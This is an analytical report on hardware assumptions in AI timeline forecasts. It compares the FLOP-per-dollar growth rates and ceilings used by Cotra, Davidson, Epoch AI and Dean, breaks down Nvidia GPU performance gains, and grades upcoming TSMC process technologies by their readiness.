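In Davidson's model, hardware improves faster as people and AI systems put more work into research, so the rate of improvement is not fixed. Epoch AI starts with a published projection of the speed of top graphics chips and adds a separate gain from specialisation, meaning designs better suited to AI workloads. The median specialisation gain is 0.1 orders of magnitude, or 1.26-fold, a year.

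Dean uses a 1.35-fold annual gain in performance per unit of chip area. A reader who wants price-performance must also check his cost figures. His cost per H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, which is also a 1.35-fold gain a year.

### Ceilings

A ceiling shows how much total progress a forecast allows:

Remaining gain = ceiling ÷ starting value

Years to the ceiling = log (remaining gain) ÷ log (annual factor)

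Cotra's spreadsheet sets the maximum at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, though physics may not permit a value that high. The maximum is 2.5 million times her original starting value, a gain of 6.4 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* similarly reports six orders, the rough guess Cotra described to Filan. At 1.32-fold growth a year, FLOP per dollar would reach the maximum after 53 years, in 2078, or in about 2070 from her revised start. These are the earliest dates, because Cotra's curve flattens as it approaches the maximum.

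The Direct Approach caps only the gain from specialisation, at 250-fold, which would take 24 years to reach at the median rate. Any limit on the rest of hardware progress must come from the chip projection that Epoch AI borrowed. The published equation also appears to use the wrong function, taking the larger of the accumulated gain and 250 when a cap requires the smaller. As written, it would give every chip a 250-fold gain from the first year.

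The same model assumes, less visibly, that owners keep chips for three years if speeds grow 30 per cent a year, and for 12 years if progress stops. FLOP per dollar therefore rises fourfold when hardware stops improving, simply because owners replace chips less often. The model also keeps the price of a top chip at $5,000, which is less than the B200 costs to produce.

Dean's forecast sets no ceiling and doesn't need one, because it covers less than three years. But he expects that after 2027 a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, will slow annual growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold.

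### Technologies named as the cause

If an author lists the expected improvements, multiplying them shows whether they add up to the growth rate. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives Cotra's list for the 20 years after 2020:

- more efficient transistors: 3-fold
- chips designed for deep learning: 6-fold
- research costs spread over longer-lived designs: 2-fold
- lower sale prices as progress slows: 2-fold
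- larger production volumes and closer optimisation: 2-fold

The named improvements multiply to a 144-fold gain. Halving prices every 2.5 years for 20 years requires a 256-fold gain, so they fall short by a factor of 1.8. On a log scale, transistors account for only 22 per cent of the 144-fold gain, specialised designs for 36 per cent and the three cost reductions for 42 per cent. The sixfold gain from specialised designs combines a gain of about threefold from moving data more efficiently with a twofold gain from replacing 16-bit calculations with 8-bit ones, according to the passages that Hadshar quotes.

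The listed gains end in 2040. Cotra's curve reaches 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, which implies a starting point of 10^17 in 2020. A 144-fold gain raises that to 1.4 × 10^19, and her ceiling is about 70,000 times higher still. She mentions unknown improvements to silicon and "exotic" hardware, with optical computing the nearest prospect and three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing further away. She would bet that these eventually carry progress beyond a "plateau". If the plateau is the level that silicon reaches after the listed gains, as one team of tournament forecasters understood it, then nearly five orders of magnitude of her forecast are not tied to any specific technology.

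Dean's list is much more concrete. He expects Nvidia's Rubin chip to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200. He attributes a factor of 1.7 to TSMC's move to its N3 process node, 1.2 to a larger die and 1.1 to other changes. These multiply to 2.2, close to his 2.4. For packaging and high-bandwidth memory, he assumes that manufacturers double capacity every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

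| Forecast | Starting FLOP per dollar | Growth | Ceiling | Named causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 1.32-fold a year | 10^24 FLOP per dollar | Transistors, AI-specific designs, lower costs; exotic hardware later |
| Cotra, 2022 revision | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 1.32-fold a year | 10^24 FLOP per dollar | Same; higher start from the A100, discounts and utilisation |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | 3.6 × 10^17, from A100 rental | Varies with research effort | Allows at least a 10,000-fold gain | Research by people and AI |
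| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | 4 × 10^17 in 2023 | Chip-speed projection × 1.26 a year | 250-fold for specialisation | Parallelism, memory, shorter number formats |
| Dean | About 10^18 in 2025 | 1.35-fold a year | None; ends in 2027 | N3 process, larger dies, packaging, memory |

### What the tournament forecasters changed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model to test how far different inputs move its result, but kept Cotra's estimate of the compute that transformative AI requires.

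| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (2022 revision) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

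With these inputs, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46 per cent to 20 per cent, and the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The most optimistic answers in the forecasters' 90 per cent range give a date of about 2065, and the most pessimistic give one after 2100.

Hadshar attributes most of the change to slower falls in price and slower growth in spending, with spending the largest single cause. At Cotra's rates, 15 years of progress would make hardware 64 times as good by 2040 and raise the cost of the largest run to $64 billion. At the superforecasters' rates, hardware would improve 13-fold and the largest run would cost $121 million. The projections therefore differ fivefold on hardware and about 530-fold on spending. The superforecasters also expect faster algorithmic progress, but this offsets only part of the difference.

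The hardware answers also contain a known error. In one team, five of eight forecasters relied on outdated prices from a Wikipedia article and predicted a higher cost of computing than manufacturers had already achieved. The question was about the retail price of a widely used processor, so it left out bulk discounts and some gains specific to AI. Since Hadshar inferred the 4.1-year halving time from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, an error in the 2024 forecast also affects the halving time.

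Forecasters still disagreed about the long run. Those who expected cheap computing pointed to optical neural networks and other new technology. Others expected slower progress, citing physical limits, diminishing returns from running more processors in parallel, and a possible war over Taiwan. One forecaster argued that chip speeds might stop rising while better memory continued to improve performance, in which case FLOP per dollar would not capture the improvement.

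The 2090 date comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, and isn't their own prediction. With those inputs, the model gives a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75 per cent chance. Transformative AI was defined for them as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent. They evidently doubted some other part of the model, such as the compute requirement or the assumption that enough compute would produce transformative AI.

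### How the early forecasts have held up

Astral Codex Ten reviews Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with the help of John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model. It finds that both forecasters were close on hardware prices and spending but far too low on algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the measured rate was 200 per cent. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the measured rate a 243-fold gain.

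Cotra's hardware and spending inputs look even more accurate when multiplied together. Her inputs for 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, give 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that year, was trained with 5 × 10^26. Some of this accuracy was luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. At the 10^18 FLOP per dollar implied by Dean's costs, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $500 million, which would make Cotra's price-performance too low by a factor of 2.5 and her spending too high by a factor of two. The superforecasters' medians imply a run of only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

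The review says that Cotra and Davidson ignored the growing length of training runs. This is not quite fair to Cotra, because her spending input is the cost of the training run, which already reflects its length.

In Crox's own runs, the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten suggests they were enough to bring Davidson's date forward to 2030. Crox also assumed that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which reduced the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes, his run reached full automation in late 2028, and his average across scenarios was 2030.

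The forecast therefore depended heavily on the compute requirement, as *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* would predict. That essay, a reply to the review, argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The 5,000-fold reduction in Cotra's update is larger than any plausible error in her hardware forecast for the 2020s. It also rests on a judgement about how much research AI could automate in 2024, which is much harder to check than the price of a chip.

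The Direct Approach has also been revised. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives a median date of 2036 for an early version, while the later version has a median of 2029. Between the two versions, Epoch AI raised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress, and its list of updates includes no change to hardware.

### Why the published totals disagree

Crox puts growth in effective compute at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold a year in recent data. Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, respectively.

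For recent data, both use threefold algorithmic progress, so they differ only in training compute. Crox uses the low end of the measured growth of fourfold to fivefold a year, which gives a combined rate of 12-fold (4 × 3). The review calculates its lower figure of 3.6-fold from spending, hardware prices and the length of training runs. The gap has little effect on a forecast, since growth of six orders of magnitude takes 5.6 years at the higher rate and 5.8 at the lower.

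The totals for the original forecasts are harder to reconcile. Cotra's inputs from 2025 onwards multiply to between 2.1-fold and 2.6-fold a year, depending on which of her algorithm and spending rates are used, which fits Crox's 2.5. A total of 3.6 with 1.3-fold algorithmic progress would need training compute to grow 2.8-fold, well above Cotra's highest expectation of 1.9-fold. An average that includes 2020 to 2025, when she expected spending to double every six months, would be higher and could explain the 3.6. It could also be a mistake, since the review gives the same number for actual growth in training compute. This discrepancy does affect dates, because six orders of magnitude take 15 years at 2.5-fold growth and 11 years at 3.6-fold.

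### Whether Cotra's result restates Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model depends mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law continues. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any finite amount of it becomes affordable, even the amount needed to simulate evolution. The model would then predict transformative AI eventually under almost any biological anchor, and the choice of anchor would mainly affect the date.

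In reply, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares continued hardware progress to the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. Every forecast assumes some background conditions, and the model is still useful because it calculates a date if they hold. But a meteor strike is very unlikely, while chip progress had already begun to slow when Cotra wrote. Hardware progress also accounts for part of the growth in her equation, so the date she calculates depends on how much that progress slows.

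Her inputs show where the objection applies. She caps spending on a training run at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. If the US economy grows 3 per cent a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, the cap reaches $2.2 trillion in 2100. At 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2.2 × 10^36 FLOP. With the largest algorithmic gain in her model, five orders of magnitude, this is equivalent to 2.2 × 10^41 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, just enough for the evolution anchor of 10^41.

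If hardware instead stopped improving after the 144-fold gain with named causes, the same budget would buy 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Even with the full algorithmic gain, this would fall short of the evolution anchor by a factor of about 30,000, and short of the central estimate of 10^37 for tasks that take months or years to give feedback. But a 1,000-fold algorithmic gain would be enough for the medium-length tasks, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and for every lower anchor. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave these anchors a combined weight of 60 per cent.

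Nostalgebraist is therefore right about the most demanding anchors and the later part of the century. For the other anchors, slower hardware delays transformative AI, perhaps by decades, but doesn't rule it out. He also mentioned in passing that Cotra's algorithm forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the larger weakness.

### Hardware gains from automated research

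Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, assumes that AI can speed up the research that produces better chips. In Crox's central run, hardware efficiency rises about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation. At Cotra's rate, that increase would take 33 years.

The named technologies fall far short of this. Cotra's gains from transistors and specialised designs multiply to 18-fold. Her remaining eightfold gain depends largely on slower progress, which lets manufacturers keep the same designs for longer, so it can't be counted in a period when designs change every few months. That leaves a factor of more than 500 unaccounted for. Even if chip designers reached Epoch AI's 250-fold cap on specialisation all at once, a factor of 40 would remain.

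New kinds of hardware would have to supply the remainder. AI might design an optical or three-dimensional processor quickly, but manufacturers would still need to build the equipment, raise yields and produce the devices in volume within the same two years. Davidson's model includes this kind of limit for the wider economy, where unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. The 10,000-fold figure comes from an equation that links research effort to progress, and a reader should treat most of it as unproven unless the forecaster can name the devices and the factories.

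Dean makes a much more modest assumption, even though he wrote for a scenario in which AI automates research by 2027. He expects automated chip design to raise average efficiency that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9 per cent. He thinks further improvements keep getting harder and that AI companies will direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

How much this affects a forecast depends on when the gain arrives. In Crox's run, about three-quarters of the growth in AI capability over those two years comes after full automation. If hardware follows the same pattern, it improves roughly tenfold before full automation and a thousandfold after. The forecast date of full automation would then depend on at most the tenfold gain, which would still take nearly eight years at Dean's normal rate.

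## Tracing where past chip improvements came from

Forecasters usually project hardware performance by extending a past growth rate, which works only if the causes of that growth can continue. Manufacturers have shrunk transistors many times, and each process node has so far led to another. Other gains are available only once. A designer who moves a calculation from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers keeps the speedup but cannot get it again by making the same change.

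Suppose a chip's successor, released six years later, is eight times as fast. Smaller transistors account for a twofold gain, and halving the number of bits in the number format twice accounts for a fourfold gain. Speed has then grown 41 per cent a year, and at that rate it would rise 32-fold over the next decade. If only the transistors keep improving, growth falls to 12 per cent a year and speed rises 3.2-fold over the decade.

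### Price-performance since 2023

The 49 per cent annual gain in chip price-performance used in earlier sections comes from a 2026 series by Epoch AI. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. The series covers 24 chips, with more weight on those with higher sales. The 90 per cent interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year.

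Growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which took 79 per cent of spending by the end of 2025. The series contains only one full change of generation, so its statistical interval cannot show whether the next change will bring a similar jump. A longer comparison partly supports the rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell product, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which is also 49 per cent a year.

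Some of the rise in average performance per dollar came from a change in which chips were sold rather than from better technology. In late 2024, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. The H20 offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so the average rose when it dropped out of sales during 2025.

### What the bit-operation measure removes

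Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits. Both come to about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second, so a switch to the shorter format does not count as progress.

This works as long as halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that one important chip, the B300, is an exception. The B300, which has the same Blackwell Ultra design as the GB300, is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its bit-operation rating is about 1.55 times as high in the 4-bit format.

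Epoch AI appears to have used the GB300's 4-bit rating when it put the chip at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The P100 performs 1.9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 16 bits gives 3 × 10^14 bit-operations per second. Two hundred times that is 6 × 10^16. Nvidia's figure for Blackwell Ultra, 1.5 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second, gives the same result when multiplied by 4 bits.

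The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, so rating it at 8 bits lowers the growth rate fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly figures from 49 to about 40 per cent a year. A forecaster who adds a separate gain for 4-bit formats to the 49 per cent would count part of that gain twice.

### How the recent rate compares with longer records

| Series | Period | Performance measured in | Annual gain per dollar |
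|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 26 of these used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 40% |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit operations | 39% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia data-centre chips | 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 24 chips weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 49% |

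The earliest of these studies combined two existing datasets of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, almost exactly the rate Cotra had assumed. For the chips common in machine-learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories choosing better chips over time, and preferred the slower one.

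The machine-learning rate has a wide interval, from about 25 to 57 per cent a year, so the recent 49 per cent is not clear evidence of faster progress. If the GB300 adjustment is right, the recent rate is 40 per cent, which matches the rate for machine-learning chips since 2006.

The 32-bit series leave out much of the improvement in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. But the chips were on average eight times as fast with 16-bit numbers and tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, as they were with 32-bit numbers. That gain equals about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate. Developers who switched formats got it in addition to the 32-bit trend, but they cannot make the same switch again.

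Del Sozzo and colleagues, based mainly at MIT, studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and found that 16-bit speed grew 62 per cent a year. Epoch AI's comparable figure was 36 per cent. The MIT group counted tensor cores as the next step in a single series, while Epoch AI analysed them separately and included many less common chips. Their estimates of growth in performance per dollar are closer, at 41 and 30 per cent a year respectively.

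### How mixing formats exaggerates progress

Nvidia often describes its progress with "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One version compares the P100's 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers in 2016 with the B200's 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers in 2024. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138 per cent a year. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a model. Del Sozzo and colleagues found no growth rate above 73 per cent a year when they kept to one number format, and conclude that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

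The number format explains only about half of that difference. Dividing the thousandfold gain by four to account for the move from 16 bits to 4 still leaves growth of about 100 per cent a year. The choice of years also matters, because the P100 belonged to the last generation before tensor cores, so a comparison that starts there includes their whole benefit in a short period.

The MIT series also contain some format changes. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years of the 16-bit series. Their 32-bit series later switches to TF32, which uses only 19 bits, according to Epoch AI.

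### One generation taken apart: A100 to H100

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. In its technical description of the H100, Nvidia says the newer chip has about six times the A100's peak performance, and divides the gain as follows:

- 22 per cent more processing units
- twice the work per unit in each clock cycle, from new tensor cores
- twice the speed again, from 8-bit numbers
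- a clock about 1.3 times as fast

This division leaves out transistors, although extra units and larger tensor cores require more of them. The table below splits the same gain differently, using transistor counts and chip areas from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* and clock speeds from *H100 white paper*, a summary of Nvidia's specifications.

| Source of gain | A100 | H100 | Factor | Log share |
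|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (million per mm²) | 65.6 | 98.3 | 1.50 | 22% |
| Chip area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 0.99 | −1% |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.41 | 1.78 | 1.26 | 13% |
| 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle | 4.1 × 10^−6 | 7.0 × 10^−6 | 1.72 | 29% |
| Number format (bits) | 16 | 8 | 2.00 | 37% |
| Peak operations per second | 3.12 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 6.4 | 100% |

The row for operations per transistor reflects the use of specialised circuits, because it rises when designers devote more of the chip to tensor cores. These circuits contributed more than density did. The change in number format contributed the most, and without it the gain is 3.2-fold.

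Part of the increase in clock speed from the A100 to the H100 reversed an earlier decrease. The V100 of 2017 ran at 1.53 GHz, faster than the A100, and the H100, released five years after the V100, had a clock speed only 16 per cent higher than the V100's.

Power is not listed separately because it acts through the other factors. A chip with a higher power limit can run at a higher clock speed and keep more circuits busy. The A100 draws up to 400 watts and the H100 up to 700, an increase of 75 per cent. On a log scale, that increase equals almost half of the 3.2-fold gain at 16 bits.

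Packaging added nothing to rated speed here, because both chips have a single logic die. It became important with Blackwell, which joins two dies through a link that Nvidia says carries 10 terabytes per second. The fastest Blackwell chips in the MIT data perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, 2.25 times as many as the H100. Nearly all of that gain came from using twice as much silicon, since each die is only about 12 per cent faster than an H100, although it has 30 per cent more transistors.

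### Performance per chip, per watt and per dollar

A faster chip is less of a gain if it also uses more power or costs more. The long-run rates in the next table are for the fastest Nvidia chip of each year in the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues. The rate per dollar is calculated from their figures for speed and release price, and the release price rose 22.7 per cent a year. Both columns use 16-bit speeds.

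| Measure | A100 to H100 | Annual gain, 2007–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 3.2-fold | 69% |
| Performance per watt | 1.8-fold | 55% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | 38% |

The H100's gain per dollar is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for 2023, when the chip cost $30,000. Those figures imply that it cost about 2.5 times as much as the A100. Buyers who moved to the H100 and also switched to 8-bit numbers got about 2.5 times as many operations per dollar, and the switch to 8-bit accounted for about three-quarters of that gain on a log scale.

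The right measure depends on what limits the developer. Performance per chip suits a forecast that counts machines, performance per watt suits one limited by electricity, and performance per dollar suits one that starts from a budget. Over ten years, performance per chip grows 187-fold at 69 per cent a year, while performance per dollar grows about 24-fold at 38 per cent a year. Applying the per-chip rate to a budget would therefore overstate the computing power it could buy almost eightfold.

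Memory has improved much more slowly. In the same MIT data, memory bandwidth per dollar rose 5.6 per cent a year, doubling about every 13 years. Between the A100 and the H100 it fell by about 40 per cent, because bandwidth rose 1.5-fold while the price rose 2.5-fold. Price-performance measured in FLOP therefore overstates progress on tasks limited by memory.

### Which gains designers can repeat

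William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. He attributed a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to manufacturing processes, 2 to sparsity, 2 to the second die, and the remaining 13 to complex instructions, which make a chip do more arithmetic for each command it processes.

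| Source | Past gain | Log share | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats, 32 to 4 bits | 32-fold | 41% | Two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Complex instructions | 13-fold | 30% | About 1.1-fold |
| Manufacturing process | 3-fold | 13% | Depends on future process nodes |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 8% | More only if models tolerate more zeros |
| Second die | 2-fold | 8% | More dies, at extra cost and power |

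Number formats cannot shrink below one bit per value. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's rated speed, so on that basis going from 4 bits to 1 would increase rated speed at most fourfold. That is about two years of progress at the pace of Dally's series, which doubles about once a year. A 1-bit value has only two possible states, and models may lose too much accuracy well before formats get that small.

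Dally's 32-fold figure for number formats is open to question, because halving the number of bits three times would give only an eightfold gain if each halving doubled the speed. Dally bases the figure on energy. Multiplying two numbers requires combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. The slides for Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*, list 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one. The energy for an addition falls less, from 0.9 to 0.4 picojoules. If formats get credit for only an eightfold gain, their share of the total gain on a log scale falls from 41 to 24 per cent, and circuit design gets credit for the difference. Either way, most of the 5,000-fold gain came from sources other than the manufacturing process.

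Complex instructions have also delivered most of the efficiency gains they can. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. An early instruction performed one multiplication and one addition for 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy went to overhead. A later one performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules. Including overhead, the energy per operation fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. Overhead now takes about 11 per cent of the energy, and removing all of it would improve efficiency by only 12 per cent.

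The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only a certain area at once, known as the reticle limit, which restricts the size of a die. Nvidia's largest dies have stayed between 814 and 826 square millimetres since 2017. A single product can exceed the limit by joining several dies, but each die adds to the manufacturing cost and needs power. A chip with two dies may be twice as fast without offering more performance per dollar.

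The manufacturing process is the most repeatable source of improvement, but Dally found that it raised performance per watt only threefold over the 12 years, or about 10 per cent a year. Transistor density has grown faster, by about 31 per cent a year between the V100 and the H100, but the energy used by each transistor has not fallen as quickly. This helps to explain why newer chips draw so much more power.

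Designers have also freed space by cutting back features that AI does not need. The B300 has very little hardware for 64-bit calculations, which matter in scientific computing, and Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that Nvidia reused those transistors for shorter formats. Designers cannot free any more space this way once a feature is gone.

### How profit margins affect the record

For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the price buyers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for these Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This difference makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, compared with 1.8 times for Nvidia's GB200.

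Most of that gap could be profit. The GB200's processor is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so its figure of 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar implies a price of roughly $33,000. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to produce, about a fifth of that price. If Nvidia sold the chip at cost, the chip would offer about nine times the H100's performance per dollar and overtake Google's chip without any change to the hardware.

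Cutting chip prices to a fifth would equal four years of progress at 49 per cent a year, but it could happen only once. In practice, prices would never fall that far, because Nvidia has to recover the cost of research and software. Dally says that a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years to design. Chips are also only part of a data centre's cost. If they make up half, cutting their price to a fifth lowers the total by 40 per cent, so the same money buys 1.67 times as much compute.

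Price changes have already had a small effect on recorded performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's performance per dollar rose 25 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025, though the chip did not change, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the real cost further. Profit margins can also rise, which lowers performance per dollar. The release prices of Nvidia's top chips have risen for years, and the published data do not show how much of the increase comes from higher production costs and how much from profit.

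### Whether new sources will replace the old ones

Counting the sources of improvement that have been exhausted can make a forecast too pessimistic, because designers have repeatedly found new ones. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic around 2015, tensor cores in 2017, sparsity in 2020, 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022, and both 4-bit numbers and a second large die in 2024. A forecast based only on the methods in use at one of these dates would have underestimated later progress.

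The overall pace has also held up. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on and I think this is the future of computing* reports a 317-fold gain in Nvidia's AI performance between 2012 and 2020, slightly more than a doubling each year. Dally's later total of 5,000-fold implies a further 16-fold gain by 2024, also about a doubling each year. Some of the new sources of improvement were predictable. Dally's 2023 slides listed numbers with fewer bits and finer scaling of groups of values as future directions, and Blackwell's 4-bit format uses both. The same list included logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition, but these were still a proposal in his 2026 talk.

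This record is good evidence that designers will find further gains, but weaker evidence that those gains will be as large per dollar as past ones. Comparing Dally's 2023 and 2026 accounts shows that the latest fivefold step combined gains of about twofold from the number format, twofold from the second die and only 1.2-fold from the manufacturing process. The second die doubled the silicon, and power rose from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,100 for the B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past rates will continue, because many improvements came from short-term measures such as shorter number formats and multiple dies.

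If the process kept improving at Dally's 10 per cent a year and nothing else changed, including the price and power of a chip, performance per dollar would rise 2.5-fold in a decade. At 49 per cent a year, it would rise 54-fold. A forecaster who uses the higher rate is relying on a further gain of about 21-fold from other sources, some of which designers may not yet have found.

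## Grading the chip technologies planned for the next decade

A forecaster who extends the recent growth in price-performance to 2036 relies on gains that no chip on sale today provides. Manufacturers are already equipping factories to make some of the technologies behind these gains, but others exist only as laboratory devices or plans.

### The four readiness grades

| Readiness grade | Evidence it requires | Example in late 2026 |
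|---|---|---|
| In volume production | Customers receive products in large numbers | TSMC's N2 process |
| Scheduled for production | The manufacturer has given a date, and customers are designing products | TSMC's A14 process |
| Demonstrated in a laboratory | Researchers have built a working device or its critical parts | Transistors stacked in pairs |
| Proposed | A plan or simulation, with no working device | Lithography beyond today's "High-NA" machines |

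An analyst's estimate of a production date is not enough for the second grade, because no manufacturer has committed money or customers to that date.

Each grade applies to a technology in a particular use. Direct bonding, for example, which joins chips without solder, is in volume production for processors but not for high-bandwidth memory. For a compute forecast, the relevant use is in large AI processors. TSMC's plans matter most because almost every AI chip company works with it.

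### Why a working device can arrive late

Small failure rates compound when a product has many parts. A 16-layer memory stack needs 16 good bonds. If each bond succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the stacks work, but at 98 per cent, only 72 per cent do.

New processes are also expensive to run at first. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that starting up N2 would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. N2 brought in 8 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If N2 alone caused the reduction, its margin was 38 to 50 points below that of TSMC's other processes. With those at about 70 per cent, every $100 of N2 revenue would have cost TSMC roughly $70 to $80 to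 produce, compared with $30 for the other processes.

Equipment can hold a technology back even when money is available. Each machine that bonds memory layers directly places about 1,600 chips an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Running 80 per cent of the time, one machine could build about 700,000 16-layer stacks a year, enough for 88,000 processors with eight stacks each. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU processors at about 800,000 in a single quarter. Supplying processors at that rate would take about 37 machines, or more once yield losses are counted. The memory maker SK hynix had reportedly ordered one production system by March 2026, for about $15 million. Thirty-seven would cost about $550 million, a modest sum for this industry, but suppliers would still have to build them and engineers would have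 to get them working.

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the factories and reach high volume. A process whose development began in 2027 would reach high volume between 2032 and 2034. Technologies still in the laboratory can therefore contribute by 2036, but a delay of a few years would push them past that date.

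### Gate-all-around transistors

A transistor's gate switches the current in its channel on and off. In the older FinFET design, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three sides of it. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one, which gives it tighter control over the current. This reduces leakage and lets the transistor work at a lower voltage. Switching energy varies with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.75 to 0.65 volts would save 25 per cent of that energy.

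N2 is TSMC's first process with these transistors. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 with good yields, and that TSMC expects to double its output in 2027. As an indication of the gain, TSMC (2026) reports that its automotive process N2A is 15 to 20 per cent faster than N3A, the older design, at the same power. Samsung also plans to use its own 2-nanometre process for custom HBM logic dies, with samples reportedly due in 2027.

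A14 is the second generation. Compared with N2, TSMC claims:

- 10 to 15 per cent more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed
- close to 20 per cent more transistors in the same area

TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028, and customers are already submitting designs. A14 therefore meets the standard for the second grade. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage.

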